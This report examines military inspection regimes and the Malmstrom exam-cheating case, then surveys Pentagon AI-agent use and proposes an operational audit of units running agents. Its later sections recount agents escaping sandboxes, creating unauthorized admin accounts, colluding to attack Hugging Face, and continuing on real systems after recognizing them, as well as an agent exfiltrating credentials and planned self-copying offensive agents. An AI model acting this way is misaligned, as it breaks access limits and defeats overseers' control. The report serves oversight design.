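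The resulting caution probably created other risks. The Air Force automatically suspended people from nuclear duties when its doctors referred them to a clinic off base, whatever the reason. A typical unit had filled at most 90 percent of its posts, and could have another 10 percent of its people suspended. About 80 people would then have to do the work of 100, or about 25 percent more work each. The board objected that the Air Force was risking exhausted guards to avoid the risk of something going wrong during a dental filling.

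By 2014 the Pentagon had dropped most of the extra demands from its directive, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had told people to stop meeting the dropped demands. According to the Department of Defense, most commanders acknowledged that they kept the old practices to protect themselves against inspectors' findings. This is strong evidence for the critics, because the commanders themselves gave inspections as their reason for doing work that was no longer required.

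The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later reported that the department and the services had rewritten their guidance around nine essential elements of reliability, and that the Air Force had centralized some of the paperwork. The Joint Staff had also changed the inspection procedures in a way that GAO said "may" reduce the burden.

The Air Force's 2025 rules let inspectors sample reliability records more freely than they could in 2023. This could revive units' old habit of perfecting their records, because they have more reason to expect inspectors to read them.

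### Cheating at Malmstrom

The most serious known case of people gaming a test in the nuclear forces involved written exams, not an NSI. Missile launch officers took three exams a month, each with about 30 questions. At Malmstrom in Montana, some officers shared the answers by phone.

Air Force investigators discovered the cheating by accident when they were looking into possible drug use by several officers and found test material on the phones of three launch officers at the base. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) describes most of what followed. Four officers were at the center of the ring, which sent answers as text messages and photographs, including a photograph of a classified answer. Evidence on the phones suggested that the cheating had gone on from November 2011 to November 2013.

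The inquiry eventually implicated 100 officers. Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, who led the main investigation, reviewed 88 cases and found evidence of misconduct in 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists what those 79 officers did:

| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
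| Knew about the cheating and didn't report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but didn't get them | 3 |

About two in five of the wing's roughly 200 launch officers were involved. The Air Force removed nine of the wing's leaders, and the wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of them had taken part in the cheating, but the Air Force held that most had failed to supervise the crews properly.

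Missile officers needed 90 percent to pass their tests, but felt they needed 100. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said they "didn't cheat to pass", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 Missileers Implicated in Cheating Scandal*. In some cases, commanders had decided whom to promote by the scores alone.

A score of 100 percent is much harder to get than the 90 percent needed to pass. An officer with a 98 percent chance of getting each question right would pass a 30-question test 99.7 percent of the time, but would get a perfect score only about 55 percent of the time. The chance of three perfect scores in one month would be about 16 percent, so even a very competent officer would need a lot of luck or some help to keep a perfect record.

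The investigators also blamed the officers' superiors. Leaders pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might otherwise fall short, according to the investigation report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. A young officer could reasonably have found it hard to tell help from cheating, though sending photographs of the answers was clearly cheating.

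The Navy had a similar case at about the same time, among sailors taking an exam for nuclear propulsion duty in Charleston, South Carolina. Welch and Harvey thought the two cases had much in common, because both exams had turned from checks of competence into events that decided careers. Sailors elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force told them that if too many people passed a test, outsiders would call it too easy. As sailors studied harder, the questions therefore became harder and less relevant.

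### Why did nobody notice?

The cheating might never have been discovered without the drug inquiry, according to the investigation report described in Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*. Malmstrom had at least one nuclear surety inspection during those two years. The wing failed it in August 2013 because of a security exercise unrelated to the exams.

An NSI could easily have missed the cheating. Inspectors test launch crews in a simulator, and officers who knew the work would have done well there even if they had cheated on the monthly tests. To find the cheating, an inspector would have had to look at how the wing ran its own exams or get someone to tell them about it.

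The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* didn't find the cheating either. The board finished gathering information in December 2012, more than a year after the first signs of cheating found on the phones, and judged the nuclear force to be professional and disciplined. Its task force included people with long experience of nuclear work, so better-qualified visitors wouldn't necessarily have spotted the problem.

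It is also unclear whether the cheating was confined to Malmstrom. Adam Lowther, a member of the investigation team, told the Associated Press that the team had interviewed launch officers at the other two missile bases and found no sign of cheating there (PBS). But former officers told NPR that people had cheated at F.E. Warren in Wyoming too (Michigan Public, 2014).

The interviews were a weak check because an officer who admitted knowing about compromised tests could lose permission to do nuclear work. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, said the Air Force had asked every launch officer to report any such knowledge as potentially disqualifying information. Investigators didn't search phones at the other bases, because nothing on the Malmstrom phones led there.

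### Did the scores become meaningless?

Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, ordered all launch officers to retake the exam after 34 officers at Malmstrom came under suspicion of cheating or of knowing about it and doing nothing. Of 472 who did, 95.6 percent passed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, and the Pentagon said this was in line with past averages. The officers knew the retake would be watched closely and may have studied harder than usual, but the result suggests that most of them could pass without cheating.

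Cheating didn't obviously inflate the scores either. In the summer of 2013, when dozens of officers were allegedly cheating, scores were among the lowest of the year, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating*. The tests differed from month to month, so the summer tests may have been harder.

The exam probably still separated officers who knew the material from those who didn't. But commanders were using it to rank the good officers, which it could no longer do, because a score of 100 might reflect either excellent knowledge or help from a friend.

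Wilson announced that the Air Force would record only whether an officer had passed. He also planned to evaluate launch officers more like aircrew, with a written exam that had open-book and closed-book parts, a simulator test and an observed shift in a real launch center, on a 17-month cycle. Pass/fail grading removes the reason to cheat for an officer who would pass with a 95, but not for one who would fail with an 85. Observing officers at work should help more, because they can't rely on answers texted to them.

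### False reports in the Army

Besides exams, people can hide errors in the reports that units constantly make about themselves. Wong and Gerras, who taught at the Army War College, argued in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) that many such reports in the US Army were false and that the Army itself encouraged much of the dishonesty.

The study's explanation is that the Army imposes more requirements than anyone can meet. A captain who has to fit 12 days of compulsory training into eight must leave something out, but headquarters expects a report that the unit has done it all, so the captain signs one. After signing enough of these false reports, officers become "ethically numb", a phrase that War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* quotes from the study.

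Charles Allen, a colleague of the researchers, writes in *Army's paradox* that the evidence came from discussion groups of officers across the Army. Such groups are good for finding out how people justify false reports, and officers have little reason to invent stories that make them look bad. But the groups can't show what share of reports is false, and officers who hear others confess may exaggerate or play down their own conduct. The study also wasn't about nuclear units, which face stricter checks and graver consequences.

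Nuclear units do face the pressure that Wong and Gerras describe. Welch and Harvey found that Air Force wing commanders and submarine commanders couldn't fully comply with all the instructions they received from different headquarters. Wong and Gerras thought that being in this position led to false reports, though the finding doesn't show that these commanders filed any.

This is a problem for one of the main replies to the critics, letting wing commanders assess their own units. By 2014 the Air Force had reorganized its ordinary inspections so units could concentrate on daily performance instead of preparing for inspectors. Welch and Harvey called this "unquestionably positive" and regretted that the change didn't yet cover nuclear surety inspections. Wing commanders now run self-assessment programs that include their nuclear work.

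Self-assessment can find faults that visiting inspectors would miss, but only if people can report them without being punished. The Defense Science Board had already seen headquarters repeatedly urge units to inspect themselves more, only for inspectors to grade them on how well they did it. A commander who expects a grade for self-assessment may prefer to find a few small faults and fix them all.

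### Asking people instead of grading them

After the cheating, Global Strike Command also asked its people what was wrong. It set up a working group of 69 people, mostly from the missile wings but with some outsiders, such as Navy submariners. The group collected nearly 2,000 surveys, some from families, and interviewed 835 people. Its work and Holmes's investigation together produced a list of nearly 400 possible changes.

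People may be more open in a survey or group interview than in an inspection, because nobody grades their answers. The board and the 2014 reviewers both found people very candid about overwork, broken equipment and pointless rules. But complaining about a missing part is much safer than admitting to cheating, and interviews at the other missile bases turned up no cheating. Surveys are probably better for finding out why people cut corners than for finding out who did.

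It is hard to tell how much these changes improved the culture. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found that the Pentagon had made progress on the recommendations from the 2014 reviews. But the command climate survey, one of the Pentagon's measures of the working environment, contained unreliable data. It is also easier to verify that a recommendation was carried out than that it worked. For example, a headquarters can prove much more easily that it issued a new rule on reliability records than that commanders have stopped worrying about those records.

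The public can't judge the reforms by inspection grades either, because the Air Force has kept those secret since 2017.

### The case for strict inspections

Preparing for an inspection does little harm if the graded task is the real job. A crew that loads training bombs all week because inspectors are coming gets better at loading bombs. Even the critics accepted this. The Defense Science Board called rigorous inspection "essential" and credited the extra inspections and oversight after 2007 with much of the recovery. It thought the risk of another unauthorized weapon transfer was near zero, as long as leaders kept paying attention.

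Without that pressure, units may practice very little, as Barksdale's bomber wing did before the 2007 flight. By 2010 the commander of one wing wanted to rehearse preparing for nuclear war every month. The board thought this was too much, but a wing that practices too often is better off than one that has barely practiced.

Malmstrom's failed inspection in 2013 also looks more useful now than it did at the time, when the Air Force spoke only of tactical errors by junior airmen. The Associated Press later obtained an internal review through a freedom of information request, and the Flathead Beacon published its story as *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014). In the exercise, attackers captured a missile silo and the security forces could not retake it quickly. The review called this a "critical deficiency".

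Stanley had described the inspection as "a pass/fail test of enormous complexity" in a statement by the 341st Missile Wing (2013). That was fair, but his wing failed because of a serious fault in something guards would have to do in a real attack. Afterward, the Air Force expanded the guards' training. Global Strike Command also sent a security specialist from its headquarters for four months to improve the wing's security force, and put him in charge of the whole wing when Stanley resigned.

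The same case shows the limits of this defense. Malmstrom's guards had known for years that inspectors might stage an attack, but they still hadn't practiced enough to be ready for this one. It took failing the inspection to make them practice enough.

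## How do military units use AI agents, and who checks them now?

Most of the AI agents that the US military has publicly described do office work on unclassified networks. Staff build many of them on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. The Army also uses agents to help defend its own networks. The public evidence for agents that attack enemy networks or support targeting consists mainly of plans, trials and unconfirmed reports.

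Existing checks cover the software, the networks and the headquarters offices in charge. The check most similar to a nuclear surety inspection (NSI) is the Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment, which evaluates how well a military organization defends its network. No publicly known inspection regularly examines how a unit's people use their agents.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the generative AI portal of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. It serves more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive but unclassified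 data.

Google added a tool called Agent Designer in March 2026, according to Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026). A user describes a task in ordinary English, and the tool builds an agent to do it. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* told all 3 million personnel that they could create agents and share them with their teams "for immediate deployment". Apparently, then, nobody has to approve an individual agent before a unit uses it on the authorized platform.

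Popular agents draft reports on lessons learned from an operation, or estimates of what a planned operation will require. A human has to review the draft before submitting it. Other agents turn images into written reports or analyze financial data. Some are much simpler and close to ordinary chatbots. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a demonstration of how to build one that relies on a single official document, such as the Air Force's dress rules.

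By mid-April 2026, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about 11 sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, people probably tried most of the others a few times and dropped them. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later page sponsored by Google, which sells the tool, claims more than half a million agents. That figure doesn't show how many are still in use.

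The department's official count of AI projects is far smaller, at 378 "use cases" in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI, so one might cover thousands of agents. A commander couldn't learn from this count which agents a particular battalion runs. The department is also exempt from the AI inventory that other federal agencies have to submit, as GAO noted in an earlier review.

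Units also get help with more ambitious agents. A Pentagon task force has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures, from MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, measure speed, not accuracy. If an officer used to spend much of those 20 minutes checking facts, some of the saving could come from checking less.

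GenAI.mil may also be moving onto classified networks. At the end of June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was looking at higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) website already describes the platform as available at Impact Level 5 "and above". It isn't clear from these statements whether staff can build their own agents on classified networks.

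### Cyber operations

Army Cyber Command has given the fullest public account of a military unit supervising its own agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of nearly a dozen people led by a colonel. In October, Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the task force had designed agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks.

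The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no outside harm. The command then lets them into the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task. As the agents learn, the command loosens their restrictions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it treated each agent "just like a human operator" and that so far none had strayed.

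This is a sensible way to introduce agents, and it includes a routine for checking the work, which many office users probably lack. But the command that builds the agents also decides when to loosen their restrictions, and the public has only its commander's word that nothing has gone wrong.

The Army is planning a second group of defensive agents, called Project Griffin. More than 100 companies applied to build it, and by October the Army had narrowed them down to two. Another team, Task Force Secure, will run it under a lieutenant colonel.

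Offensive agents are harder to assess. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents The Intercept obtained about an Army program called ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that can find targets on an enemy network, copy themselves onto other devices and delete themselves afterward. According to the project's page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The agents are also meant to send as little as possible back to the Army, so anyone investigating a mistake later would have few records. It isn't known whether a working version exists.

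The National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, may already use a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report of this use. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report, and it was unclear whether the model had been used in live operations.

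### Targeting and command

The military has used AI to support targeting for years, though not necessarily as agents. Its Maven system, which dates from 2017, finds and identifies objects in images and video. GAO describes it as a way to direct analysts to unusual or significant activity. An analyst who relies on Maven can overlook what it misses, but software that marks a vehicle in an image has much less freedom to act than an agent that can choose its next step.

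The Department of War (2026) wants to go further. Its January AI strategy lists seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is for AI agents that support battle management and decisions, from campaign planning to carrying out a strike. The strategy describes this work as "development and experimentation", so it isn't evidence that combat units already depend on such agents. Another project, Enterprise Agents, covers office work.

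Each project has one accountable leader, who reports every month to the deputy secretary and the chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The law firm mentions this monthly reporting together with "aggressive timelines", so the reports may deal more with progress than with safety.

The Marine Corps is also testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with headquarters. Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing an agent system for cyber operations. Both are among the ten projects that GAO reviewed, according to *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

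Responsibility for some of this work may soon change. In the fall of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo issued two months later set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What do existing checks cover?

| Check | What it examines | When | Possible consequence |
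|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Security of a system on a network | Before use, then at renewal | The system may not run on the network |
| Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment | How well an organization defends its network | Periodically | The organization has to fix weaknesses |
| Review under the autonomous weapons directive | Certain weapons that can select and attack targets on their own | Before development and again before fielding | The weapon doesn't go ahead |
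| Operational testing | Whether a major system works in realistic conditions | Mostly before full production | Delay or redesign |
| Inspector general and GAO audits | Programs and the offices that manage them | When Congress asks or the auditors choose | Recommendations |

The first of these, the authorization to operate, matters most for office agents because it allows GenAI.mil onto the network. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the authorization showed the agents met "rigorous security controls" and worked within clear boundaries. These controls should reduce the risk of an agent leaking data, but they don't show whether the captain who has to review an agent's draft report reads it.

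The Pentagon is also trying out AI agents for parts of the authorization process, according to Edwards. Stanley said that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type "massive pages of documents". This could free experts to examine the system, but they could also end up approving documents that neither they nor the applicant has read closely.

Weapons get a more demanding review. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive probably wouldn't require this review for an agent that writes reports or helps plan a campaign, because such an agent isn't a weapon that selects and attacks targets. Congress has taken a broader approach in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a Pentagon team to develop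 a standard way of assessing AI models. But even a very good assessment of a model wouldn't show whether a particular unit uses it carefully.

Andrew Mapes, then the acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, argued against slow approvals, saying that the military couldn't take five or ten years to introduce new technology while its adversaries moved faster. His colleague Robert Malpass said a test team had worked "tirelessly" on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work that involves AI. The argument for speed is stronger when an agent drafts travel forms than when it operates on a live network. It is also mainly an argument against long delays before fielding, so a unit could start using an agent quickly and still have someone check it every few months.

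### How the cyber inspection changed

The Pentagon used to check network security with the Command Cyber Readiness Inspection. Charles Wille, an official who helped run the program, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Has a New Cyber Resiliency Assessment Program* that it "had a rigid scoring model with rigid checklists." Officials also said the inspections couldn't cover the more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments the department runs worldwide.

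JFHQ-DODIN (2024), the headquarters that defends those networks, spent four years changing the program from a test of compliance into a test of operational readiness. After a nine-month pilot, it launched the Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment (CORA) on March 1, 2024. The Department of Defense's *JFHQ-DODIN Officially Launches its New Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment Program* (2024) lists a smaller "attack surface" (fewer ways for an intruder to get in) and a more proactive defense among the principles that CORA measures. Assessors prioritize defenses against methods that attackers often use, such as gaining a first foothold, obtaining higher privileges and moving to other machines.

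Suppose an office hasn't updated the software on 40 printers and on one server that anyone can reach from the internet. If inspectors counted overdue machines, the office could improve its score most by updating the printers first and the server last. An assessor who considered how an attacker would get in would start with the server.

This change addresses one of the main complaints about nuclear inspections, that units spend their time perfecting whatever inspectors count. But it relies more on the assessors' judgment. In 2008 the Defense Science Board found that vague manuals had led to long disputes between Air Force nuclear inspectors and the units they inspected. Good training can reduce this problem. The 688th Cyberspace Wing started the Air Force's first CORA team with six cybersecurity specialists, who had to be trained and certified.

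CORA can't give every network the attention that a nuclear wing gets. At a hypothetical pace of one network per team per month, thirty teams would need about 42 years to assess 15,000 networks, so the headquarters has to choose which ones to assess.

An assessor could find some faults in a unit's use of agents this way, such as an agent that has an administrator's account when it needs only to read files, or one that stores its password where others can see it. These are ordinary security weaknesses, whether a person or an agent uses the account. But the network could still be secure while an agent with the right permissions keeps ordering the wrong spare parts and nobody notices.

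CORA is also not fully independent of the units that build agents. Eubank said Task Force Lexington was sharing its tools with the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, which launched CORA under an earlier name. Assessors who use the Army's agents would understand them better but may find it harder to criticize them.

### An agent nobody had approved

Recurring visits can also miss an agent that is present only briefly. In October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code agent to a Pentagon system on the unclassified network. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the agent ran for about two months with the contractor's administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

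Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. The company didn't say whether it denied that the connection took place. The Pentagon wouldn't discuss the status of its systems.

If the report is right, the agent wasn't one of the hundreds of thousands on GenAI.mil, and the platform's authorization wouldn't have covered it. According to TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'*, the contractor's credentials let the agent past the controls enforced at login. Assessors who visited once a year on a random day would have about a one in six chance of arriving during any particular two-month period. Automatic monitoring of accounts and outgoing data would be much more likely to catch such an agent in time.

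### Who checks whether units use AI responsibly?

The Pentagon's AI oversight office is the Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganized. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

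The council where different parts of the department discuss these issues stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't meet again until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems more collaboration could have helped with.

Even a fully staffed division would have mixed responsibilities. Officials told GAO that the division's job is to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to remove policy obstacles. These aims conflict when an agent does badly in a test, because the division then has a reason to want the agent in use and a reason to stop it. The services and agencies do most of the work on responsible AI themselves.

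The rules are also fairly weak. A 2021 memo set out six principles, one of which calls for monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the memo was "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the department's hundreds, but the people building a system should know who will monitor it once it is in use.

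Congress requested GAO's review in connection with the fiscal 2025 defense bill, and GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* similarly examined how that office governs and buys AI. Audits like these can show that a headquarters lacks staff or clear rules, but they aren't designed to pass or fail a particular battalion.

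### What the checks leave out

An intelligence section might use an agent to write reports on images. A captain is supposed to compare every draft with the image but now lets most drafts go out unread, like the supply sergeant who began approving orders in batches. The authorization to operate remains valid because the agent still runs on an authorized platform. CORA assessors might find the section's network in excellent condition. GAO could interview the officials who manage the platform without learning that the section exists.

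The unit's own inspector general could examine the section's use of an agent. Military inspectors already examine ordinary work, and Air Force Global Strike Command's no-notice visits consist mainly of watching daily operations. But an inspector would need to know that the section uses an agent and what the captain has to check. Even the captain's commander may not know these things when a tool lets anyone build an agent and share it the same day.

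## What could a recurring audit of such a unit check?

An operational audit, a recurring check of how a unit uses its agents in daily work, would send an auditor to that intelligence section to watch the captain. The auditor would also need to know which agents the section has, what they can access and how people respond when one goes wrong. The graded areas of a nuclear surety inspection (NSI) are a good starting point because they cover similar problems, such as unauthorized changes and guards who have never practiced.

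The table below adapts those areas to a unit that runs AI agents. No service has publicly adopted such a list. The pairings with nuclear areas and the proposed critical deficiencies are inferences from the nuclear rules and from civilian incidents in 2026. Nobody has published a trial of them on a real unit.

| Check | Closest NSI area | Evidence to ask for | Possible critical deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
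| Inventory | Management (daily accounting for weapons) | The unit's list of agents, accounts and credentials, and a second list from network records | An agent that nobody answers for can change a live system |
| Settings and permissions | Tools and equipment, use control | The approved settings, the current ones, and a test of the limits | An agent can do something dangerous that its approval ruled out |
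| Human approvals | Technical operations | Approval times, recent decisions, drafts with planted errors | Staff approve high-impact actions without examining them |
| Operators | Technical operations, personnel reliability | A randomly chosen operator's response to a wrong action | The person on shift can't recognize or stop a dangerous action |
| Shutdown | Nuclear control orders, use control | A timed live drill and a search for remaining activity | The unit reports an agent stopped while a copy is still working |
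| Planted instructions | Security | An exercise with an opposing force | The agent obeys, and nobody limits the damage |
| Logs | Management | A full reconstruction of sampled actions | The unit can't establish how a serious action came about |
| Waivers | Management (exemptions from the rules) | Each waiver's reason, owner and end date | An agent keeps dangerous access under an expired waiver |
| Incident reports | Management | Alerts and logs, compared with the reports sent | The unit knew of a serious incident and told nobody |

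A unit can fail an NSI because of one critical deficiency, so auditors should use the label "critical" sparingly. A missing inventory entry is a clerical fault if the agent answers questions about dress rules, but it could justify failing the unit if the agent can reconfigure a network. Auditors would therefore sort the unit's agents by the harm each could do and spend most of their time on the most dangerous ones. The Department of the Air Force already bases its inspection sampling on risk.

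### What existing proposals cover

The closest published proposals deal mainly with the software and its records. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list five things an auditor must be able to establish after an agent has acted: what it did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They reviewed six prominent open-source projects and reported 617 security findings, which they take as a sign that many agent systems lack even the basics. But a system could meet all five conditions and accurately record a captain's approval of every draft without showing whether the captain read any of them.

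*AgentLens* (2026) covers audits before deployment and assumes the auditor can see the agent's source code, configuration files, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings. An auditor of an agent already in use needs much of the same material, mainly to check whether the agent still matches it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes an "independence-graded" protocol for auditing agents.

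In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, also announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate published it as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organizations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, control their privileges strictly and monitor them continuously. The US Army's cyber agents already work on part of the Pentagon's network, which is arguably not a low-risk task.

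An auditor could turn most of this advice into criteria, but someone would still have to decide how far a unit may depart from them and still pass.

### Finding every agent and account

The unit would give the auditor a list of its agents. Each entry would name the responsible person, the task, the model version, the accounts and credentials the agent uses, and the systems it can reach. The auditor would then build a second list from the network's account and traffic records and compare the two. Another office keeps those records, so the unit can't easily alter them to hide agents missing from its own list.

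An incident at OpenAI shows why this comparison matters. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when some of the agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

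Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's technical report describes two weaknesses that an inventory check might have exposed. Many test runs shared one credential, so no one could tell from its use alone which agent had acted. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Those accounts wouldn't have been on a list of approved accounts, so comparing that list with the system's records should have revealed them.

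The setting was unusual because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with its normal safeguards switched off, and the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an office agent would misbehave. It is better evidence that a capable organization can lose track of what its agents are doing.

An inventory of accounts can also miss an agent that uses a person's account. The contractor who reportedly connected a personal agent to a Pentagon system gave it the contractor's own access, so a list of accounts could have looked complete. To find such an agent, the auditor would have to check each account's activity, for example whether someone who normally works days is making hundreds of requests an hour at night.

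### Testing the settings

The auditor would compare the agent's current model version, standing instructions, tools, spending limit and network access with the ones an official approved. The auditor should also have the unit try some harmless actions that these settings are supposed to block, such as opening an outside web page or placing a test order above the agent's limit.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where such a test would probably have helped. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told Claude in writing that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Claude reached the real systems of three organizations while looking for its simulated targets. The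 first incident was in April, but neither company noticed the mistake until late July.

An attempt to reach an outside address would have shown that Anthropic's instructions and intentions were both wrong. Comparing the two would have missed this because they agreed. Anthropic said that carefully checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

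Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, or how well their behavior fits what people want. If so, the incidents are a good argument for auditing the unit as well as the model. However, Anthropic has an interest in this interpretation, and some of the models' behavior is evidence against it. In four runs, an older model recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and continued.

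Settings can also drift after a successful test. OpenAI warned in its technical report that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can create a gap, so establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough. An automatic daily comparison would catch many such changes. The auditor could test this check by having someone make a harmless unapproved change and seeing whether an alert follows.

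### Are the approvals real decisions?

An auditor could start with approval times, which are easy to check. If the captain approved 40 image reports in six minutes, each got nine seconds on average, which is hardly enough to open the image. That doesn't prove carelessness, because the captain might have read the drafts earlier and approved them together. So the auditor could pick three of the reports and ask the captain to explain, with the image on the screen, why each was right.

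The share of drafts that the captain rejects is less informative, because a share of zero could mean either that nobody reads the drafts or that the agent is very good.

Planted errors give better evidence. With the commander's agreement, the auditor would add some drafts with clear mistakes to the captain's queue and make sure that none could leave the section. A captain who reads a random half of the drafts, and spots every mistake in those, has only a 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, chance of catching all of five planted errors. A few planted errors can therefore expose someone who barely reads the drafts. They are much worse at distinguishing a careful reviewer from a nearly careful one, since someone who catches 95 percent of errors would still catch all five about 77 percent of the time.

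The auditor should also find out what the captain could see when approving. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a rule blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the record omits the blocked attempt, nobody can tell whether the agent properly corrected the email or evaded the rule. A person who approves the second version without knowing about the first is making a poorly informed decision.

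If a unit responded to such an audit by requiring approval for everything, it would probably make matters worse, because the sergeant approved supply orders in batches when there were too many to read. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. An auditor who finds hundreds of trivial approvals a day could reasonably tell the unit to stop requiring most of them.

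### Can the operator stop a wrong action?

The auditor would choose an operator at random from the duty roster, as NSI inspectors choose crews, and keep supervisors out of the exercise. In an isolated copy of the system, the agent would start doing something wrong, such as deleting a folder it should only read. The operator would have to notice, stop the agent and tell the right person.

Noticing a problem may be easier than responding to it well. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 5 another alert led them to a serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, before the people in charge of incident response understood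 how much the agents were communicating.

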